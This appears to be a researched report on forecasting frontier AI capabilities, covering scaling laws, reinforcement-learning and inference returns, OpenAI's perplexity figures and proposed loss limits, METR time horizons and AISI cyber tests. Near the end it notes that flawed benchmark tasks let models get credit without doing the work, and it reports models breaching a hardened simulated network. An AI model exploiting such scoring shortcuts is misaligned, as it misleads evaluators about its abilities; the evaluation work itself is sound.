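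*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a further complication with multiple-choice tests. A model's loss depends on the probability it gives to the right answer, but its test score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. If a larger model raises the right option's probability from 20% to 30% but one wrong option's from 10% to 40%, it now gets the question wrong even though its loss on the right answer has improved.

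### How reliably loss predicts test scores

Developers often forecast in two stages, first predicting loss from compute and then predicting a test score from loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (December 2024), Bhagia and colleagues used this method to predict the scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from a series of small models trained with about 1% of the larger models' compute. Their predictions were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, which is larger than the gain many developers report for a new release.

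A broader check had worse results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend only 39% of the time. In the other cases, they stayed flat, jumped, moved erratically or got worse as loss fell. Small changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could make a predictable task unpredictable.

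Krajewski and colleagues were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025). They fitted test scores directly to training compute, without predicting the loss first. On several popular tests, a simple curve described the scores well and extrapolated better than the two-stage method, in which errors in the first stage carry over into the second. Their models had up to 17 billion parameters, and they kept the amount of training text per parameter fixed when fitting the simple curve.

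The two findings are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues controlled how they trained their models and studied tests on which small models already do better than chance. A developer, who has the same control, can forecast results on such tests quite well. Outsiders usually have neither the small models nor the details of the training, and the abilities they most want to know about are often ones that no small model has.

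### GPT-4.5 as a test of more pretraining

GPT-4.5 is the best public example of what a much larger pretraining run achieves when the model isn't also trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI gave it only ordinary post-training. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in a GPT version number means roughly ten times more pretraining compute. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's announcement, compares it with GPT-4o, the company's previous general-purpose model, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

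| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o's errors removed | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 39% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 38% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 30% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 19% | 81.1% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | 17% | No score |
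| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 12% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 11% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 improved on every test, with the largest gains on factual questions and science and small gains in programming. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, they preferred GPT-4.5's 57% of the time on everyday questions and 63% on professional ones.

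o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 by 51 points on competition mathematics and 23 points on SWE-bench Verified. But it got only 15% of the factual questions right, since a small model has less room to store facts and reasoning rarely recovers one it never learned. Anyone who needed a model to solve equations was better off with o3-mini, and anyone who wanted to know a minor poet's date of birth was better off with GPT-4.5 (though they would still have been wise to look it up).

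GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 and had better data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compute, and the table probably understates what GPT-4.5 gained over GPT-4. OpenAI also did not publish the compute for any of these models. GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for text the model read and 15 times as much for text it wrote, and customers had to decide whether the improvement justified the price. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers within five months.

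### What more reinforcement learning buys

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, showed two other ways to use compute. One chart plotted o1's accuracy on AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used at inference. In both, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time compute grew by the same factor. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders could not tell how much compute a given gain required.

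Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran a much more open study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent over 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time comparing training methods, and called the best combination ScaleRL. They found that a model's success rate on new problems follows an S-shaped curve, which one can write as:

*P* = *P*₀ + (*P*max − *P*₀) / (1 + (*K*/*C*)^s)

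*P*₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, *P*max is the ceiling that the rate approaches, and *C* is the compute spent so far. *K* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. If *s* is one, a model has made 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of *K*, 50% at *K*, 91% at ten times *K* and 99% at a hundred times *K*. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 41% of the possible gain if the developer starts at *K*, but only 8% if the developer starts at ten times *K*.

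Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run, and it correctly predicted the model's success rate up to 100,000 hours. Many of the methods they compared changed how fast a model improved but left its ceiling about the same. A few choices did change the ceiling, as did the starting model. An 8-billion-parameter model had an estimated ceiling of 61% on their mathematics problems, compared with 71% for a much larger one. The larger model also surpassed the smaller one's results using a sixth of the compute.

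In the study, reinforcement learning looks nearly as predictable as pretraining, at least within a single run. But the validation problems came from the same source as the training problems, and it is easier to predict a model's performance on the kind of problem it trains on than its improvement at a different kind of task, such as running a laboratory.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more sceptical about the returns. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he read the slopes off OpenAI's charts and found that accuracy rose about half as fast with reinforcement learning compute as with inference compute. To match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord also cites estimates that 100 times more pretraining compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. He concludes that matching the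 improvement from one whole-number GPT version to the next would take roughly a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

A related essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, gives a reason for this. In pretraining, a model gets a correction after every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that the model gets between a thousand and a million times less information from reinforcement learning than from pretraining with the same compute.

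Ord argues that reasoning models could still improve quickly in 2024 and 2025 because developers were starting from very little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning makes up 1% of the cost of training, multiplying it by ten raises the total cost by only 9%. Once it makes up half, multiplying it by ten makes the model five and a half times as expensive. Developers could therefore buy several large improvements cheaply at first, but they can't do so again once reinforcement learning is a large share of the cost.

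His million-fold figure is less reliable than this argument because it rests on charts for one early model and one mathematics exam, and assumes that the training method stays the same. Counting bits may also undervalue what the model learns, since learning that a long proof works can be more useful than learning which word comes next on a web page.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning. The further-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when both had hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training had mostly made the models more likely to find answers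 they could already reach. But in *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia found that, after much longer training, their model solved some problems that the original failed however many times it tried.

If Yue and colleagues are right, pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and a developer who neglects pretraining will eventually have no abilities left for reinforcement learning to bring out. The larger model in the ScaleRL study had a higher ceiling, which fits this view but does not prove it.

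### What more inference compute buys

A developer or customer can also get better answers from the same model by using more compute on each problem. On the AIME math exam, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. When OpenAI had it make 64 attempts and took the most common answer, it scored 83%. This used 64 times the compute and removed about a third of the errors.

An early version of o3 showed a similar pattern on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in December 2024 that the model scored 75.7% with a limited budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, which nearly halved its errors. If a model's score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in inference compute, each gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

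Extra attempts help more when a computer can check the answers. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave a model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software repairs. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, counting a problem as solved if any attempt worked. Good tests could identify a successful repair automatically, but without them somebody would have to read up to 250 attempts to find it. Choosing the most common answer does not solve this, because Brown and colleagues found that it stops helping after a few hundred attempts.

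Ord also points out that a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but somebody has to pay for inference every time the model is used. A mathematician might spend $1,000 on one proof, but a company answering a million customer emails could not spend that much on each. A forecast that depends on heavy inference may therefore come true for the mathematician years before it does for the company.

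### OpenAI's own figures for loss

For more than three years after GPT-4, outsiders had little idea how much OpenAI's pretraining had improved. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for its base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports them as log-perplexity, another name for average loss. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

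Perplexity is e^*L*. A perplexity of two means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, its figures convert as follows, with the geometric average of the probabilities in the last column.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token |
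|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

These losses are all far below 1.69, the floor in the Chinchilla formula, because code is more predictable than general web text. The floor for OpenAI's code must be lower, but OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know how much lower.

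This makes it hard to say how large the improvement since GPT-4 has been. If the floor is 0.50, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the reducible loss, which would take about 20 times as much compute at the Chinchilla rate. If the floor is 0.65, the same fall removed 58% and would take about 300 times as much. These figures illustrate how much the result depends on the floor, but they don't estimate how much compute OpenAI used, because the Chinchilla rate comes from different text. Pachocki expects measured progress to slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence.

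The figures also do not separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI automating the work. It says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If so, loss could fall quickly even if compute did not grow.

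Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi therefore credits post-training and reasoning with almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. This suggests that reinforcement learning and inference greatly improved the models, as we would expect from Ord's account, in which early gains took little compute.

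thezvi also notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses. A base model at about that level had disappointed people in early 2025, when OpenAI gave it no reasoning training, but 14 months later was good enough for the company's flagship. GPT-4.5's benchmark scores therefore probably understated what its pretraining had achieved.

OpenAI argues that pretraining creates abilities and that later training mostly brings them out. Pachocki's main evidence is that new abilities appeared as loss fell: fluent conversation with GPT-3.5, useful step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4, and advanced mathematics and cybersecurity once loss was below 0.8. thezvi accepts this account of events but doubts it shows that lower loss caused the mathematical results. Nearly everything about the models was improving over the same period, including the reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that loss doesn't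 capture the gains from reasoning.

Other critics doubt that losses can be compared across models. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that loss depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. For example, two equally good models might each have a total loss of 800 on the same file. If one tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, the first model averages 0.80 per token and the second 1.00.

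This could affect OpenAI's own series. thezvi relays a concern that the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, the later models would look worse than they are, and there might have been some real progress in the years that look flat. Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts it but thinks it's possible because OpenAI admits it has only a little test text.

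Microsoft avoided the tokenizer problem by using the same tokenizer as OpenAI. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, said this was close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. He suggested that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte instead, which divides the total loss by the file's length in bytes rather than by the number of tokens. They would still need a shared test set, and few companies will want to give rivals their private code.

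Pachocki also wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss, or past limits on other measures, until they can monitor AI systems well enough. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus thinks perplexity would be a much better basis for this than compute alone, because a developer could stay within a compute limit and still improve its models by making its methods more efficient. A limit on loss would account for those gains but miss improvements from reinforcement learning and inference. O'Shei would rather test what models do in isolated environments, because a model's skill at predicting tokens does not show what it will do with access to other software. Researchers at Google DeepMind have pointed out that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

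The proposal sets no initial limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that it also doesn't specify what developers would have to achieve before going further, how anyone would measure it or who would check. Pachocki gives only an example of such an achievement, a successor to the tools that monitor models' written reasoning.

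Even with years of private measurements, OpenAI cannot use loss to predict particular abilities. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that models would improve at mathematics and cybersecurity when they did. He expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

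## Can benchmark scores be predicted before a model exists?

People outside a company can forecast its next model's scores by extrapolating from the scores of earlier models, even though they can't see the company's training runs and usually don't know how much compute it is using. For a model a few months away, the better forecasts typically miss by about ten percentage points. Forecasts for a year or more ahead can differ greatly depending on which past results the forecaster uses.

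### Extending a curve

The simplest method is to plot past models' scores against their release dates or training compute, draw a curve through them and extend it. A straight line would eventually pass 100%, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve:

score = *g* + (1 − *g*) × σ(*a* + *bx*)

Here *x* is the release date or the logarithm of training compute, and σ is the function from the ECI formula that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The score from pure guessing, *g*, is 25% on a test with four options per question. The slope, *b*, sets how quickly scores rise, and *a* moves the curve left or right.

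David Owen predicted scores from compute in this way in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). According to *Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024), his best versions used one curve for all developers' models, which made them easy to apply to a new model but less accurate. Many developers train small models on more text than the Chinchilla formula gives for their size, because small models are cheaper to run. Owen therefore converted each model's compute into the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss.

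Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who reused this adjustment, report that Owen could predict a model's overall score on BIG-Bench but not its scores on individual tasks. Averages are easier to predict because some of the errors cancel out. If a forecaster misses by about 15 points on each of 25 tasks, and the misses are unrelated, the predicted average will be off by about three points.

Suppose the best score on a test was 10% in January 2025 and 30% in January 2026, and that guessing scores 0%. To extrapolate, the forecaster converts each score to log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), which rise in a straight line when the scores follow an S-curve. The log-odds are −2.20 and −0.85, a rise of 1.35 in a year. Another rise of 1.35 would bring them to 0.50 in January 2027, which is a score of 62%.

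| Assumption | January 2027 | January 2028 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 10% and 30%, ceiling of 100% | 62% | 86% | April 2028 |
| First score was 7% | 71% | 93% | October 2027 |
| First score was 13% | 55% | 78% | November 2028 |
| Ceiling of 90% | 60% | 80% | Never |

Changing the first score by three points in either direction changes the slope, which moves the forecast for January 2027 by seven to nine points and the predicted date of reaching 90% by six or seven months. On a test with 100 questions, chance alone will often move a score of 10% by three points.

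The ceiling makes little difference at first. Curves with ceilings of 90% and 100% both pass exactly through the two known scores and are only two points apart a year later, so early results can't show which is right. But only the curve with the 100% ceiling ever reaches 90%. Mistakes in a test's answer key can create a ceiling below 100%.

### Predicting one test from others

Compute is a poor guide to scores when some developers use it much more efficiently than others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided this problem by predicting scores on one test from scores on others. They collected results for 77 pretrained models from 21 families, such as Meta's Llama 2, which comes in several sizes.

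Models that do well on one test usually do well on the rest, so a few combinations of scores, called factors, can summarise all the results. The first factor was roughly an average of all the tests and explained nearly 80% of the variation in results. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together, the three explained about 97%. Within each model family, the first factor rose by a steady amount with each doubling of compute, though the amount differed between families.

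To predict scores on a new test, Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-curve relating a model's three factors to its score. They allowed the curve's ceiling to fall anywhere between 80% and 100%, and the best-fitting ceiling was usually 100%. For most tasks, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then used it to predict the scores of 30 larger models. The predictions worked well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. Predictions from compute alone were much worse.

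They also used the results of much weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task. The prediction relied heavily on scores on HumanEval, the programming test.

Researchers can easily adjust a method until it fits models that already exist. Ruan and colleagues therefore published their curves in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including the very large Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were accurate. This is better evidence than the original test, although it covers only four months, before reasoning models came out.

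The method estimates a model's score on a harder test from its scores on ordinary ones, so it cannot predict the scores of a model that does not exist yet, such as GPT-7. For an existing model, it can save the cost of an expensive evaluation.

Polo and colleagues came closer to a true forecast. Their method, Sloth, uses the scores of one small model to predict those of a larger model in the same family. It assumes that a model's level in each skill depends on its number of parameters, *N*, and training tokens, *D*:

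skill = *e* + *b*₁ ln *N* + *b*₂ ln *D* + *b*₃ (ln *N*)(ln *D*)

Each family has its own efficiency, *e*, but all families share the three *b* values. Sloth can therefore estimate the *b* values from other families and needs only one small model from a new family to estimate its *e*. Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks and 30 families, and it was often more accurate than curves based on compute alone. They found that reasoning depended mostly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depended heavily on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

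Sloth could help a company decide whether to train a larger version of a model it already has. It is less useful to outsiders, since developers of the leading models rarely publish *N* or *D*. Polo and colleagues warn that the most accurate version of Sloth might fail on a model very different from those used to fit it.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) objects that the main factor in Ruan's method mostly measures a model's size. Kearns also argues that the method fits the quirks of particular tests because it treats every score as exact. An alternative that allowed for measurement error and separated size from ability better predicted scores on tests not used to fit it.

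A factor that measures size may still be useful for forecasting if bigger models keep getting better scores, but size and scores don't always rise together. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so a curve based on compute would have predicted a worse model.

A language model can also make the forecast. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), researchers gave GPT-5 written descriptions of benchmarks and asked it to predict the scores. Its predictions were off by nearly 15 points on average. They were about as accurate for results published after its training data ended, so it was probably not just remembering scores. This error is a useful baseline for the other methods, because a curve that misses by 15 points is no better than an informed guess.

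### From a date to a general score to a test

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods for predicting the best score at a future date without knowing anything about the model that would achieve it. Two methods predicted the benchmark score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either an Arena rating or Ruan's first factor, and then used it to predict the score.

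The idea behind the middle step is that general ability has risen more steadily than scores on any one test. The step also gives the forecaster more data, because results from weaker models can help show how ability translates into a score, even though they don't show how fast the best models are improving.

They compared the methods by using earlier models to predict later models' scores, which were already known. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for the best models on six benchmarks, in percentage points, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

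| Middle step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

When predictions went through an intermediate measure of general ability, release date worked better than compute, probably because later models benefit from better methods as well as more compute. But general ability does not fully determine the score on a particular test. In a separate check on all the models, predictions were still off by about seven points when they started from a model's actual general factor, and eight when they started from its actual Arena rating.

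For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used a model's release date to predict its Arena rating, then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. The general factor had done slightly better, but many leading models lacked the benchmark results needed to calculate it, while almost all had Arena ratings. They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software problems. One assumed a simple harness with a few basic tools, and the other the best public harness. The choice of harness already made a large difference, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple harness and 62% with the best public one.

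They predicted that by January 2026 the best models would score 54% with a simple harness and 87% with a better one. (Their list of contributions gives 55% and 85%.) For Cybench, a computer security test, they predicted 55% and 66%.

Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the strongest models at the start of 2026, and Anthropic had reported a score of about 81% for it on SWE-bench Verified. The higher forecast was about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error. This is a good result, though it is only one test on one date. The lower forecast is harder to judge because it assumed that models would not use extra inference compute, and reasoning models routinely do.

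The forecast was also too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the effect of reasoning models. One possible explanation is that their curve levels off at 100%, while faulty problems in the benchmark may keep the highest achievable score below that.

Their forecasts of when a model would reach a given score were much vaguer. Their best guess for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, they expected models to match human experts around December 2026, but the range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much help to an employer deciding when to act.

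### METR's doubling times

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Time horizons have no ceiling, so forecasters can extend them without an S-curve, assuming that they keep doubling at a steady rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but that progress might have sped up since 2024.

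METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, using a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used METR's data to estimate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or four months if it included Claude Mythos Preview. AISI used the 80% horizon, so its figure is not directly comparable with METR's.

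The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes when METR tested it, and applies each rate.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 39 hours | 280 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours | 1,600 hours |

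At the slowest rate, the forecast is for tasks that take a person about half a working week after one year and less than two weeks after two years. At the fastest rate, it is for tasks that take more than two weeks after one year and about nine months after two. All these forecasts extend the same series of measurements.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 196 days, that range alone would put the one-year forecast anywhere from 10 to 44 hours.

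Some of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. With the old tasks, METR found a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The revision raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper.

A doubling time of around four months is probably best for a one-year forecast. The 196-day figure depends heavily on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which developers built with quite different methods. The 89-day figure is based on fewer models, and METR gave no margin of error for it. The figure since 2023 has a range of 107 to 161 days and roughly agrees with AISI's calculation.

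However, METR's current tasks could not show which forecast was right, because all four one-year forecasts are above 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that point.

### A cyber trend that broke upward

AISI also measures time horizons on its own computer security tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. It uses an 80% success rate and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

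In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, new results had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by 5.9 in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

The February estimate had looked robust because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. This check shows whether the trend so far depends on a single unusual model, but not whether the next model will follow the trend.

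AISI could not measure how far the two new models had exceeded the trend. Only six of its tasks were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and completed the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. AISI said it was unclear whether the results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The security research firm Lyptus found a similar acceleration with a separate set of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Time horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also found that raising the token limit from two million to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That increase equals about ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7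 months, so a forecast of a time horizon needs to include a token limit.

AISI was surprised again in December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and had predicted that no model released that year would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks after it, succeeded in every run it finished.

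An S-curve would not have helped AISI here, because a pass rate of zero has no finite log-odds. A forecaster who has only seen models score zero on a test therefore has no trend to extrapolate. Models can also keep improving after they succeed every time, without any change in the pass rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

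The test was easier than AISI had intended because a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines outside them. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. AISI's prediction might have lasted longer if it had built the network correctly. Even so, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers the results a minimum and sees no evidence that the acceleration in cyber abilities will slow.

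### Why extrapolation fails

Forecasters who extend a curve fitted to past models assume that developers will keep improving models in roughly the same way. Pimpale and colleagues based nearly all of their predictions on models whose gains came mainly from pretraining, just as reasoning models were starting to change where gains came from. A forecaster could fit a new curve after a new method appears, as AISI did by measuring from late 2024. But that leaves few models to fit, and the forecaster has to decide whether the change is permanent.

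Forecasters always have few data points, because only a few models lead the field in any year. METR's revised estimates cover 14 models, 11 of which were the best available when they came out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization may test a model long after its release or not at all, so the trend depends partly on which models it had time to test.

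Short records make it hard to tell how wrong a long forecast might be. Some of the periods in Pimpale's backtest lasted only two months, so its typical error of 9.5 points is a reasonable guide to errors over the next few months, but probably too low for a forecast two years ahead.

The choice of benchmarks can also mislead. Pimpale and colleagues looked for difficult tasks with solutions that are easy to check. Such tasks make sense for a test, but developers can also use them for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. So models will probably improve faster on them than on work that a computer can't mark, such as advising a client or managing a team.

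Arena ratings have their own problems as an intermediate step in forecasting. Kearns cites research showing that companies distorted the rankings by reporting only some of their models' results. The gaps between old and new models on Arena's general leaderboard are also small now, so a forecaster who relies on them might predict too little progress on difficult programming tasks.

Flawed test items can affect both the slope and the ceiling. In its January revision, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed another 53. Many had confusing instructions or scoring mistakes, or let a model get credit without doing the work. A model that finds such a shortcut looks more capable than it is, while a scoring mistake can make a correct solution count as a failure. These flaws matter most when scores are high, because the few tasks the best models still fail may be the broken ones.

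## Was GPT-5 the improvement people expected?

GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 but only slightly better than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. Most forecasts had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, but once people could use it, they compared it with o3, and many felt let down.

### What people predicted

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates doubted early on that GPT-5 would be a major improvement. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau, according to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*. Woznicki's *Bill Gates already said 2 years ago that ChatGPT-5 wouldn't be a revolution* dates the interview to October 2023. Gates said that he could be wrong and that many good people at OpenAI, including Altman, disagreed with him. He still expected AI to become cheaper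 and more reliable within two to five years.

In January 2024, Gates interviewed Altman and asked him for the main milestones of the next two years. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'* quotes the answer, in which Altman named four areas:

- **Multimodality:** speech in and out, then images, and eventually video.
- **Reasoning:** perhaps the most important area, since GPT-4 could reason "in only extremely limited ways".
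- **Reliability:** if you asked GPT-4 a question 10,000 times, one of the answers would probably be pretty good, but the model didn't always know which. Altman wanted users to get that answer every time.
- **Personalisation:** different people want different styles and different assumptions from the same model.

Windows Central presented these as promises about GPT-5. But Gates had asked about a two-year period, which left room for several models.

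Altman made a more specific forecast on 18 March 2024, when he told Fridman that he expected GPT-5 to differ from GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 (*Transcript for Sam Altman*). He said GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with where OpenAI needed to get to. He was excited about GPT-5 because the models were improving "across the board" rather than getting better in one area and worse in others. He also expected upcoming versions to make up far fewer facts, though he didn't think OpenAI would solve the problem that year.

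Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth College's engineering school in June 2024. The school's own account, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), reports her saying that computers might show PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks in the coming years. Asked for a date, she replied, "A year and a half, let's say", which would have been December 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. She did not name a model in her forecast.

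Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of language models, expected less. In March 2024 he predicted that GPT-5 would either be disappointing or not come out that year, and it did not come out. At the start of 2025, he suggested in *Review of past predictions* that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model that year either, by which he meant a huge leap forward in every area, as judged by community consensus. He had low confidence in this prediction. He thought there might instead be more models like o1, which were very good at tasks that suited their training but only a little better than GPT-4 at others.

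Shortly before the release, Marcus wrote that GPT-5 would be "a lot better than GPT-4". He added seven pessimistic predictions, including that it would still make stupid errors, invent facts and reason unreliably about the physical world. At the end he revealed that he had copied almost every word from his December 2022 essay about GPT-4 and changed the number. He had a fair point about how persistent these faults are. But predictions that fit two successive models don't help anyone estimate how much better the second will be.

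OpenAI's stated plans for GPT-5 were mostly about convenience. Fortune (2025) reported in February that GPT-5 would replace the menu users picked models from. Altman wanted a system that "just works", with free access for everyone and higher levels of intelligence for subscribers.

The most discouraging forecast came from inside OpenAI. About a week before the launch, The Information reported that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* summarises the leak. OpenAI's tests had found gains in programming, mathematics and following complicated instructions, such as those for handling a customer service request. The model was also better at judging how much computation a task needed. But as recently as June, according to The Information's sources, OpenAI had no model in development that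 it thought good enough to call GPT-5.

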